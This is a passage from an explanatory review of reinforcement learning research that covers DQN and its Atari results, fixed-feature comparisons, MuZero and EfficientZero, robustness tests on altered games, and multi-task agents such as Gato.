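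Kaelbling's example is convolution, which makes a network apply the same small filter everywhere in an image. If a layer turns one greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels into another, and every output pixel can depend on every input pixel in its own way, the layer has 100 million weights to learn, whereas a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter has nine. The restriction is reasonable because, in most images, an edge in one corner means much the same as an edge in another. Kaelbling would like to find equivalents for other kinds of reasoning, and has suggested some forward search, some notion of abstraction and the idea that objects exist.

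Kaelbling's objection rules out only the extreme view that a designer should contribute nothing. It doesn't justify hand-written models of particular tasks, because they lack the generality of convolution, which a designer builds in once and which helps with cats, road signs and X-rays. It is also compatible with the argument for learned representations, since James and colleagues also assume that the world consists of objects, and Kaelbling expects that algorithms will eventually construct good abstractions. How much a designer should contribute depends on how hard it is to collect enough data, and pretraining may make this easier by letting many tasks share the same data. Kaelbling considered what to build in and what to learn the most compelling question on the way to human-level intelligence, and said that the field was still missing ideas.

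### Which representations are worth keeping

An agent that learns its own representations also has to decide which ones to learn, since it cannot represent everything. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose that it should favour those that most expand what it will be able to model and plan. In their system, the agent builds a limited model for each environment and keeps a library of reusable parts. When it cannot calculate the value of a new part exactly, it uses the estimate

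q × (total increase in success rates) − λc

Here q is the estimated probability that the part is valid, the increases are for sample goals that the agent could not reliably achieve before, c measures the resources needed to store the part, and λ sets how much weight c gets. Suppose an agent considers adding the concept "locked". It is 90% confident that the concept is valid, and the concept would raise its success rate by 0.7 on one goal and 0.6 on another. If λc is 0.2, the concept scores 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.2 = 0.97 and the agent adds it. A wallpaper-colour concept that helped with no goals would score −0.2, even if it described the room accurately.

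They first tested whether people choose representations in this way. Seventy participants investigated how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another, and at each step chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and chose medium more often with practice. Those who chose it more often achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24). The proposed measure predicted participants' choices better than a measure based on how much information they would gain.

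The same measure also helped artificial agents. In simulations, using it to choose representations improved transfer between tasks more than better exploration did. In a planning task where the agent had to invent its own concepts, it built smaller libraries that generalised better than those of competing methods. This advantage disappeared when Dai and colleagues removed the measure.

This is a more demanding test of Konidaris's argument than the Minecraft levels, because no designer supplied a fixed list of concepts. But a large language model proposed the candidates, so the agent did not invent its concepts from its own experience alone, and many of the useful distinctions may have come from text that people had written.

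## What the Atari results show about learned representations

DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, which made it the best-known evidence that an agent can find its own representation. Veness cited it as an agent that does well without a list of hidden states, and Konidaris suggested that it had learned an abstraction. To judge these interpretations, it helps to know what the Atari tests measure and why DQN did well on them.

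### A test of general competence

Bellemare and colleagues argued that a handful of benchmark problems cannot measure general competence, because researchers can fit a method to the problems they know, and nobody counts the expert effort needed to adapt it to the next one. They wanted problems varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent what an agent might meet in practice, and designed by an independent party to keep out experimenter bias.

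Atari 2600 games meet these conditions fairly well. Companies released over 500 of them for a console first sold in 1977, and designed them to challenge people. All the games use the same 160 × 210 pixel screen and at most 18 joystick actions, so one program can attempt any of them. A modern computer can run them at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the normal speed.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed tuning a method on a few training games and then testing it, ideally only once, on others. In their own experiments, they tuned on five games and tested on 50 more, chosen at random from a list of suitable ones. One method, which tried to detect and classify the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games and much worse on the rest. Reporting only the first five would have made it look better than it was.

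Only the learning algorithm and its settings carry over from the training games to the test games. The agent starts each test game knowing nothing, and in these experiments it practiced for 5,000 episodes before its score was recorded. The procedure therefore measures how widely the learning method applies, but doesn't test whether a trained agent could cope with an unfamiliar game.

The first results were modest. The learning agents used linear methods, which compute the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-defined features, such as "there is some red in this part of the screen". The agents beat simple baselines, such as always taking the same action, in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was to avoid losing points by not playing.

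### How DQN learns a game

DQN replaced the hand-defined features with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced it on seven games, and *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) applied an improved version to 49.

The network estimates a quantity called Q(s,a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Training repeats the following steps:

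1. The agent takes the last four screens it has seen, converts them to greyscale, shrinks each to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks them. The stack contains 28,224 numbers.
2. Convolutional layers look for the same small patterns everywhere in the stack. Fully connected layers then combine the results from the whole screen and produce one number for each available action, the network's estimate of Q.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Some of the time it takes a random action instead, in case it discovers something better.
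4. It stores the experience (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, where r is the reward and s′ is the next stack of screens. The 2013 version kept the latest million frames.
5. It draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce its error on them.
6. At regular intervals, it copies the weights to a second network, the target network, whose weights θ⁻ stay fixed until the next copy.

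The error in step 5 is

L(θ) = E[(r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ))²]

The first two terms in the bracket add up to the target. They are the reward the agent received and the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, as estimated by the target network. The last term is the network's current estimate. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The agent moves left and earns 1 point, and the target network's estimate for the best next action is 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. The current estimate is 1.97 below the target, so training raises it a little. Over many such corrections, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that led to a score.

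Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks often became unstable. One reason is that successive screens are nearly identical. If the network starts to favour moving left, its next few hundred experiences will mostly come from the left of the screen, and it may lose its ability to play on the right. Drawing old experiences at random from the replay memory breaks up these runs of similar screens. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely without this replay. The target network deals with another cause of instability. If the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, every correction to the estimate would also move the target.

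None of these steps refers to a ball, a brick or an alien. The reward that trains the agent to choose moves also determines which patterns the network learns to detect. In Pong, for instance, the trained network gave moving down a value of −0.9 when that move would have missed the ball and lost a point, while its value for moving up stayed high. To value the two moves so differently, the network had to extract something about the positions of the ball and the paddle from 28,224 numbers.

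The network's designers still chose how many screens to stack and how large to make the filters. They also changed every reward to +1, −1 or 0 during training so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring, which meant the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one.

### Scores on 49 games

The 2013 version of DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture, algorithm and settings across all 49 games they tested, and DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them.

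Since each game counts points differently, they compared DQN with people using a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. In Wizard of Wor, random play scored 563.5 points, the tester 4,756.5 and DQN 3,393.3, so DQN's normalised score was

100 × (3,393.3 − 563.5) / (4,756.5 − 563.5) = 67.5%

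"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" counts a score of at least 75% of the human tester's as broadly comparable. DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games, but not in Wizard of Wor.

The normalised score can be misleading when the tester barely beats random play. If random play scored 900 and the tester 1,000, an agent with 2,000 points would get 1,100%. A few such games can dominate an average, so the number of games above a threshold is usually more informative. A score of 100% only matches one tester playing without sound, and in some games the best players can score well above that.

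DQN succeeded at games as varied as a side-scrolling shooter, a boxing game and a three-dimensional car race. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and destroy many bricks. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes an independent implementation that replicated the results, but warns that the network's performance fluctuates during training.

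DQN's lowest normalised scores came in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump over gaps and avoid a skull before earning anything. If the first reward required ten correct choices in a row among 18 actions, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until the player earns a reward, every experience in the replay memory has a reward of zero, so the network has nothing to learn from.

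Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, tested a remedy on these two games. They started a similar network's training from points that human players had reached, closer to the rewards. The network did substantially better than earlier learning methods, although it still received only pixels. This suggests that the main obstacle was finding the rewards, and that a convolutional network could represent the screens well enough to make progress.

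### Hidden velocity and flickering screens

An Atari agent never observes the full state of the game, which is held in the console's memory, so Mnih and colleagues described the task as partially observed. A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the right move for the paddle is unclear. They formally treated everything the agent had seen and done as the state, but in practice they gave the network only the last four screens. If the ball is at column 40 on one screen and column 43 on the next, it is moving right, and the network can learn to detect that difference.

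A short stack of frames works because Atari games rarely hide anything important for long. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked for games among the 49 that remained partially observable when the agent had the last four screens, and could not identify any. This was their judgement, not a proof, and it may be wrong for games with several rooms, where a player cannot see what is happening in the rooms off screen. But it explains why DQN can do without a belief state in most of these games. In a building full of identical corridors, four images would not be enough for a robot to work out where it is.

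To make the problem harder, Hausknecht and Stone hid each screen completely with probability 0.5. An agent given the last four screens would then see at most one of them about 31% of the time, which is too few to work out a velocity. They replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with a recurrent layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM). This network received one screen at a time and had to store any information from earlier screens in its memory. They compared it with a DQN that received a stack of the last ten screens and so had fewer than two visible screens only about 1% of the time. Both networks trained on ten steps of history.

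The table shows average scores on five of the ten flickering games.

| Flickering game | Recurrent network, one screen at a time | DQN with stacked screens |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Beam Rider | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Frostbite | 414 | 436 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,739 | 1,824 |

In Pong, the recurrent network won comfortably and the stacked one lost. Parts of the recurrent network's memory responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which no single screen could show. But Pong was an exception. The stacked network did better in Beam Rider, and the differences in the other eight games were not statistically significant. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic benefit over stacking. Recurrence did help when networks trained on normal screens were tested on flickering ones. Both networks got much worse, but the recurrent network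 kept more of its score at every level of flickering.

Their recurrent network had to infer the effects of its own moves from the screen alone. The exact rule for updating a belief uses the agent's last action as well as the new observation. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, 2017) gave a recurrent network both inputs and report that it learned better in several partially observable tasks, including flickering Atari games. So a detail of the POMDP formalism helped people design a network that keeps no explicit belief.

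These experiments support Veness's view that an agent can handle some partial observability without modeling the hidden states. They are a weak test of Kaelbling's view, because a flickering screen comes back without the agent doing anything. Unlike an agent listening for the tiger, the agent here gives up nothing to see more, so it can do well without reasoning about the value of information.

### Similar scores from fixed features

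In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested whether DQN succeeded because it learned a representation suited to each game. If so, a method with one fixed representation for every game should do much worse. They found that it did almost as well.

Liang and colleagues noticed that DQN's designers had built three useful assumptions into the network. Convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, the stack of screens shows movement, and the filters are about the right size to detect the small objects in early video games. They wrote these assumptions into features by hand, one at a time, and gave the features to a linear learner, which could adjust each feature's weight but could not create new features.

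They started from features that divide the screen into 224 tiles and record which of the 128 possible colours appear in each. An agent with these features has to learn separately, for every part of the screen, that a bullet just above its ship is dangerous. Liang and colleagues then made three changes:

| Feature set | What it added | Games in which it improved on earlier sets | Average score in Pong |
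|---|---|---|---|
| B-PROS | The position of one colour relative to another, anywhere on the screen | 41 of 53 | 10.9 |
| B-PROST | The position of a colour now relative to another colour five frames ago | 40 of 49 | 18.9 |
| Blob-PROST | Connected regions of a single colour, in place of individual pixels | 29 of 49 | 20.1 |

The best possible score in Pong is 21, and the best linear methods before B-PROS had averaged about −19, close to losing every point. The final set has over 114 million possible features, though most never occur in any given game. B-PROST can express, for example, that a yellow pixel was two blocks above where the green pixel is now (Machado, 2016, *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*). If the agent's ship is green, the yellow pixel may be a missile coming down.

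Liang and colleagues compared Blob-PROST with DQN on the 49 games from the 2015 DQN paper. They trained their agent 24 times on each game, using the same number of frames as DQN in each run. The agent's middle-scoring run beat DQN's score in 21 games, and its best run did so in 32. The middle run reached 75% of the human score in 20 games and the best run in 34, while DQN reached that level in 29.

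Neither comparison is quite fair. Taking the best of 24 runs favours Blob-PROST, since DQN had only one run per game. But Mnih and colleagues reported the best version of the network from any point during that run, which hides cases where the agent learned to play well and then got worse. They also ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life, which gave it information about the game that Liang and colleagues did not use. Liang and colleagues conclude that Blob-PROST is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

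DQN tended to be better than Blob-PROST at shooting games and at games that depend on the layout of the whole screen, such as Breakout. Blob-PROST's features describe pairs of objects, so they capture that layout poorly. Blob-PROST did better in some games with rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it averaged 778 points. Liang and colleagues speculate that rare rewards make it hard for a network to learn a representation and a policy at the same time, whereas a learner with fixed features only has to learn the policy.

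This is strong evidence against the claim that DQN's scores required a representation tailored to each game. Most of the improvement over earlier methods seems to have come from general assumptions about space, movement and objects, which people supplied for both DQN and the fixed features. This fits Kaelbling's view that the right built-in structure can save a great deal of learning. Mnih and colleagues showed that DQN got worse without its convolutional network, but they had not compared DQN with fixed features as good as these.

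The result is weaker evidence against learned representations in general. Liang and colleagues designed their features after studying DQN, and for a console with 128 colours and blocky graphics. A chess piece in a photograph is not a connected region of one colour, so Blob-PROST would be useless to Konidaris's chess-playing robot. Convolutional networks, however, work well on photographs. Even on Atari, treating neighbouring pixels as one object probably hurt performance in Asterix, where Blob-PROST scored about half as much as B-PROST. Machado himself considers the ability to learn representations essential for intelligent agents and calls fixed ones an intermediate step towards general intelligence.

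### Agent57 and MuZero

Later agents scored far higher than DQN. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark in all 57 games of the by then standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. Its most distinctive part, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), is a meta-controller, which adjusts during training how much the agent explores and how far ahead it values rewards. Agent57 also has a recurrent memory and receives internal rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it has something to learn from before it scores any points.

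These additions mostly concern exploration, memory and delayed reward. Agent57 still processes the screen with a convolutional network much like DQN's. Along with Hosu and Rebedea's experiment, this suggests that DQN's worst failures came more from how it searched for rewards than from how it represented the screen. Agent57 also needed vastly more playing time than a person would.

MuZero, another DeepMind system from 2020, added planning. Bellemare and colleagues had already shown how much planning could help. They let a tree search use the Atari emulator as a perfect model of each game, and their two search methods beat every learning agent and baseline in 49 of 55 games. In Seaquest the better one scored 5,132, against 665 for the best learner. But it took about 15 seconds to choose each action and, like IW(1), it needed the emulator. MuZero learns its own model and searches inside it:

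1. A network turns the recent screens into a list of numbers, which serves as the starting state.
2. A second network takes a state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
3. A third network takes a state and predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.
4. MuZero uses these networks to search a tree of possible action sequences, and it chooses its next action from the results.
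5. Training compares the predictions with what happened in actual play. It corrects the predicted rewards and values, and makes the third network's suggestions more like the choices that the search settled on.

Suppose MuZero considers two sequences of two actions, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first earns a predicted reward of 1 and then 0, and leads to a state worth 2. The second earns 0 and then 1, and leads to a state worth 4. Their values are

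1 + 0 + 0.99² × 2 = 2.96

0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 4 = 4.91

MuZero would therefore favour the second, even though it pays nothing at first. It calculates this without generating a single image of the game.

MuZero's learned states are unusual because they only have to support good predictions of reward, value and choice of action, whereas DreamerV3 trains its states to reconstruct the screen. MuZero can therefore ignore a decoration on the screen that never affects the score. This is close to what Konidaris asks of an abstraction. MuZero also uses its representation for planning, as he and Geffner think a general agent should, and it searches over states that no person defined.

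MuZero learns a model from experience, plans with it, and then learns from the plans, which makes it difficult to treat learning and planning as rivals. MC-AIXI-CTW had already combined the two, and its search and POMCP's belong to the same family as MuZero's. This does not show that MuZero was influenced by POMDP research in particular. In Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, who co-led the work on MuZero, traces this kind of search to board games such as backgammon and Go.

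MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, whereas the search tree of a POMDP planner such as POMCP branches according to what the agent might observe. In the tiger problem, MuZero's search could not plan one response to hearing the tiger on the left and another to hearing it on the right. Any benefit from listening would have to come from the value it had learned for the state after listening. This limitation matters little in Atari games, which are deterministic, so the agent's actions almost always have predictable results.

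Antonoglou said that people have used MuZero to compress YouTube videos, which is some evidence that its way of learning and planning is useful outside games. But he considers games a limited test, because the real world is messy and unbounded.

### Seeing the state and representing it

A lesser-known Atari result separates partial observability from representation better than any of the high scores do. Before DQN, Bellemare and colleagues gave one of their linear learners the console's memory instead of the screen. It received all 1,024 bits and every pair of bits, so nothing about the game was hidden. To their surprise, it did no better overall than agents that saw only the image. It was much better at Boxing, but in the shooting game Zaxxon it scored 304, against 3,365 for the best image-based learner.

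An agent can therefore see the entire state and still play badly if the state is in a form its learning method cannot use. An alien's position may be spread across several bits whose meaning depends on other bits, while on the screen the alien is a patch of colour in a particular place. For these games, finding a usable encoding was a bigger problem than recovering hidden information. This supports Konidaris's argument, which did not depend on hidden states.

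Mnih and colleagues also found some direct evidence that DQN learned such an encoding. They let it play Space Invaders for two hours and mapped the activity of its last hidden layer, placing similar patterns of activity close together. Screens that looked alike were usually close together, but so were some that looked different, when the agent could expect about the same reward from them. For example, screens with and without the orange bunkers were close together if they came from near the end of a level, because the bunkers hardly matter by then. Screens from human play also appeared among DQN's own, so the encoding was not specific to the situations that its own policy produced.

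A map of one game is only suggestive, and Blob-PROST shows that good scores alone do not prove that an agent has learned anything so refined. Still, the Atari results show that an agent can learn to extract what it needs from raw pixels and use it to control a game, without a designer describing that game. This approach works best when rewards are frequent and the last few screens show nearly everything that matters, and a network trained on one game could not play another well.

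## Whether agents trained on games can handle changed or new tasks

A network trained on one game cannot play another, but this would matter little if it could master any new task within an hour. The more slowly an agent learns, the more it needs skills that still work when the task changes. Researchers have tested learning speed by limiting how much an agent plays, and they have tested whether skills carry over by altering the games after training.

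### From 39 days of play to two hours

Agents usually train on 200 million frames of an Atari game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 1/500 as much. An agent gets 100,000 actions on each of 26 games and repeats each action for four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames per game, or 1.85 hours according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

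MuZero did badly on this budget, with a median score of 23% of the human one. Its model learns only from rewards, values and choices of move, and two hours of play may contain few rewards. EfficientZero, the agent introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), gives the model more to learn from:

1. The model takes the current state and an action, and predicts the next state.
2. After the agent acts, it encodes the real next screen as a state.
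3. Training makes the prediction more like the encoding.

A state has at least a few hundred numbers, so every step now provides hundreds of corrections, even when the score does not change. EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human scores on both the mean and the median after two hours of play.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a descendant of DQN, reached a similar level without planning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists its changes in order of importance, starting with a larger network and then more training on each observation. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF does best with eight updates per step, or 32 times as many. A network trained this much on so little data gradually loses its ability to adapt, so BBF also resets some of its weights from time to time. Further down the list is a discount factor that rises from 0.97 to 0.997 during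 training. This keeps early learning simple, because a reward 100 steps away counts for only 5% of its value at first, compared with 74% by the end.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved how the agent uses old experience. A stored game records the reward an earlier, weaker version of the agent got after a move. EfficientZero V2 instead uses its model to estimate how well the current version would do from the same position.

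| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times as much play | 220% | 96% | not reported |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 190% | 116% | 14 of 26 |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | 15 of 26 |
| EASimulus (2026) | 182% | 77% | 12 of 26 |
| Stabilised Q-learning (2026) | 180% | 105% | 14 of 26 |

The last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which identifies a problem in DQN's training rule. Suppose an agent moves left and scores a point. The next screen looks almost the same, so raising the value of moving left on the first screen also raises it on the second. The first value's training target is calculated partly from the second value, so the first value rises again. If the agent replays this one experience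 often enough, its estimate can climb towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The remedy is to exclude the action just taken from the next actions considered in the training target after a reward.

This method has the highest interquartile mean in its comparison, 107% against 104.5% for BBF. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games cannot dominate it. But the comparison leaves out both versions of EfficientZero, which have higher means and medians. Scores have improved modestly since 2021.

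The averages also hide large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 scored 1,383% in Breakout, which alone adds 53 percentage points to its mean, but 0.1% in Private Eye and zero in Freeway. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) notes that the 26 games require no advanced exploration or memory, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks in which much of the state is hidden.

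Feigenbaum and colleagues also tested larger versions of BBF. Making its network five times wider raised the number of weights from about 39 million to 210 million but lowered its interquartile mean from 84% to 72%. Five separate networks of the original size, with their estimates averaged, scored 96%. All three versions used fewer updates per step than BBF at its best. These results are mixed evidence on whether the method is a "dead end" in the scaling sense. Extra capacity helped only when people redesigned the method to use it, and the gain was modest for eight times the computation.

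### What EfficientZero showed about progress

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, argued about what EfficientZero implied. Christiano expected progress to be fairly steady in economically important fields, because many people work on them, which makes large jumps rare. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, if the reports were true, falsified this view at the frontier of research most relevant to general intelligence.

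They agreed that percentages of the human score were a poor measure of the jump. Yudkowsky wanted to know how many frames the previous best method would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as many for an efficient version of MuZero. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher, but that even a fourfold gain would fit the recent pattern. He guessed that recent gains had been about fourfold one year and twofold the next.

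Christiano also pointed out that MuZero had never been the best method on this benchmark. The best had been SPR, which learned to predict its own future states but did not search. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano believed that most specialists would have expected the combination to work. Few people had tried it, because good search was difficult to implement and the benchmark had little economic value. Yudkowsky replied that the work leading to general intelligence might be just as neglected shortly before it succeeds. Christiano accepted that his position depends on this being false.

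Later results favour Christiano's reading of EfficientZero itself. BBF reached a similar level with a different method within two years, and no comparable jump on the benchmark followed. But these results don't settle the underlying disagreement, which was whether the decisive work on general intelligence will come from a crowded field.

A side remark by Christiano is more useful on the question of narrowness. He thought that learning to play 57 Atari games jointly was a more interesting problem than learning one of them very quickly. He also said that learning a game from two hours of pixels has nothing to do with how people learn one so fast. An agent like EfficientZero spends much of its two hours learning to recognize what is on the screen, whereas a person already knows what a ladder is and that touching a skull is usually a bad idea.

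### Easier games, lower scores

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues, centres on this contrast. Its example is Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN trained for over 900 hours and still played far worse than people who had practised for two hours. Agents trained on two hours of play have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. EfficientZero reached 5% of the human score in Frostbite, EfficientZero V2 25% and BBF 54%.

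Lake and colleagues also pointed out that a person who can play Frostbite can pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once. DQN cannot, because its network stores only how many ordinary points each move is worth. An agent with a world model might do better, since it could keep its predictions and plan for a different reward. However, a model like MuZero's would have the same trouble if it had discarded information that didn't affect the original score but matters for the new goal, such as which floes the player has already touched.

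Also in 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a deep RL agent on Breakout and then changed the game by moving the paddle up a little or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent played much worse. Their own system, Schema Networks, learned rules about how objects affect one another and handled the changes well, but it received a list of the objects instead of raw pixels.

A weakness of such tests is that a changed game may simply be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. They could not edit the games' code, so they wrote a tool called HackAtari that overwrites chosen parts of the console's memory during play. It offers over 200 variations of 33 games, including these:

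- In Freeway, all the cars stand still.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player are gone.
- In Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stop moving.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields are one or three pixels further to the right.

Their clearest example is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work from the same group found that agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle when they return the ball. In the altered game, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is. A person who watches the ball barely notices the difference. Maps of which pixels influence the agent's choices do not reveal the shortcut, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

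Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and two of its descendants, C51 and i-DQN, along with PPO and IMPALA, which adjust a policy directly. They also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen. All had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. On about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent scored significantly lower than on the originals. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, held up best among them and stayed above the human benchmark on average. But on the 15 variations that people also played, IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten games, and the others did worse.

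For comparison, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, mostly by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation has a new maze. The agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell even further.

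Two features of this comparison favour the people. They always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. A stricter comparison would have let the agents train on the variation for 15 minutes too. The agents should still have coped without this training, because someone who has learned to cross a busy road needs no practice to cross an empty one. But the experiment combines the agents' reliance on the wrong cues with their inability to detect that those cues had stopped working.

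The title is also broader than the experiment can support. Blüml and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "intelligence" they mean the ability to adapt to simpler versions of a task. Their evidence is strong under that definition. It undermines the common interpretation of the Atari scores that an agent which plays as well as a person must have understood the game in a similar way.

Describing the screen as objects helped, and made agents immune to changes of colour. One type of object-based agent, which makes decisions with a readable tree of rules, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops, because an agent can represent the opponent's paddle perfectly and still rely on it for the wrong reason. This counts against the view that good representations are the main thing missing for a general agent, since these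 agents already had much of what Konidaris asks for and still learned policies that failed under many of the changes.

### Delay, forgetting and a real joystick

John Carmack, co-creator of the video games Doom and Quake, runs the AI company Keen Technologies, whose researchers include Richard Sutton. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he argues that the usual Atari experiments leave out several things that any real-world agent has to deal with.

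One difference is timing. Usually the game waits for the agent to choose an action and then carries it out at once, whereas in reality the world keeps moving and actions take effect late. Carmack notes that people need over 160 milliseconds on average to react in simple online tests. That is about ten frames, or two to three decisions for an agent that acts every four frames. When he delayed actions in the emulator, most of the older algorithms that learn without a model got worse gradually. Many of the newer, high-scoring ones failed badly, because they predict the results of an action as if it happened immediately. Some of the data-efficient agents are also far too slow to play in real time.

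A delay makes even a fully visible game partially observable, because what happens next depends on actions the agent has chosen that have not yet taken effect and do not appear on the screen. With 18 possible actions and a delay of three decisions, the same screen can occur with 5,832 different queues of pending actions. The textbook remedy is to include the queue in the state, which restores the Markov property. Carmack agrees that a hard-coded queue would recover much of the lost performance, but he thinks it avoids the real problem. A designer can add the queue only if the delay is known and constant, and in a physical system the delay varies.

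His team built such a system. A camera watches the screen of an Atari console, motors move a real joystick, and a laptop runs an agent that learns as it plays. Joysticks and motors broke repeatedly, but the hardest part was reading the score reliably. An emulator provides the reward directly, but here the team had to write several programs to read digits from the camera image, and they dropped some games because the score was not always visible. An agent that learns everything else for itself can still depend on a person to supply its reward, and that work is specific to each game.

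Carmack's other main concern is learning games in sequence. A person who returns to a game after years away keeps much of the skill, but an agent that learns one game, trains on others for millions of steps and then returns to the first starts out playing almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, so it retains something, but Carmack considers the loss unacceptable. This happens because the neural network uses the same weights for every game. Each correction for the current game slightly changes the network's output for all the others, and over billions of steps even small random changes destroy an old skill.

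Learning a long series of tasks also makes networks worse at learning new ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* suggests one reason in its analysis of Q-learning. As the agent reuses old experience more heavily, a few weights in some layers grow much larger than the rest, and the network adapts more slowly. The paper's remedy, like BBF's, is to reset the affected layers. Carmack takes the success of such resets as a sign that something fundamental is wrong. Resetting is an awkward remedy for an agent that is supposed to accumulate skills, because it deletes part of what the agent has learned. BBF can relearn the deleted part from stored experience of the one game it plays, but an agent that had learned a hundred games would have to store and revisit experience of all of them.

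Carmack proposes a benchmark in which an agent cycles through a set of games several times, and only its scores in the last cycle count. The agent would not be told which game it was playing. To do well, it would have to learn quickly, remember old games and use them to learn new ones, and it should at least beat BBF learning each game from scratch. Doing well on this benchmark would be closer to general intelligence, as critics and defenders both use the term, than getting higher two-hour scores.

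### One agent, many tasks

These failures all involve agents trained on one game at a time. Training on many tasks together avoids part of the problem, because the network keeps receiving corrections for every task. Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), used one set of weights for 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score in over 450 of its control tasks.

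Gato shows that one network can hold many skills, but it learned them mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, many of which had trained by RL on a single task. To test transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training and then trained Gato further on demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with three of them, but not with Boxing, the only Atari game among the four. Carmack cites Gato as a case of negative transfer, in which learning other games first made a new game harder to learn.

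*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported a more encouraging result on Atari, where a single network played 41 games at 126% of the human level overall. The network learned from recordings of DQN agents at every stage of their training, so the recordings contained bad play as well as good. It learned to predict the next action from recent screens and the score that followed. At test time, it predicts the next action on the assumption that a high score will follow, and takes that action.

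Lee and colleagues left five further games out of the network's initial training. They then trained it on a small sample of recorded play from each, and it generally did better than networks with no earlier training. This shows transfer between Atari games, but the transfer was modest, because the network didn't play the new games well at first and needed recordings of another agent playing them.

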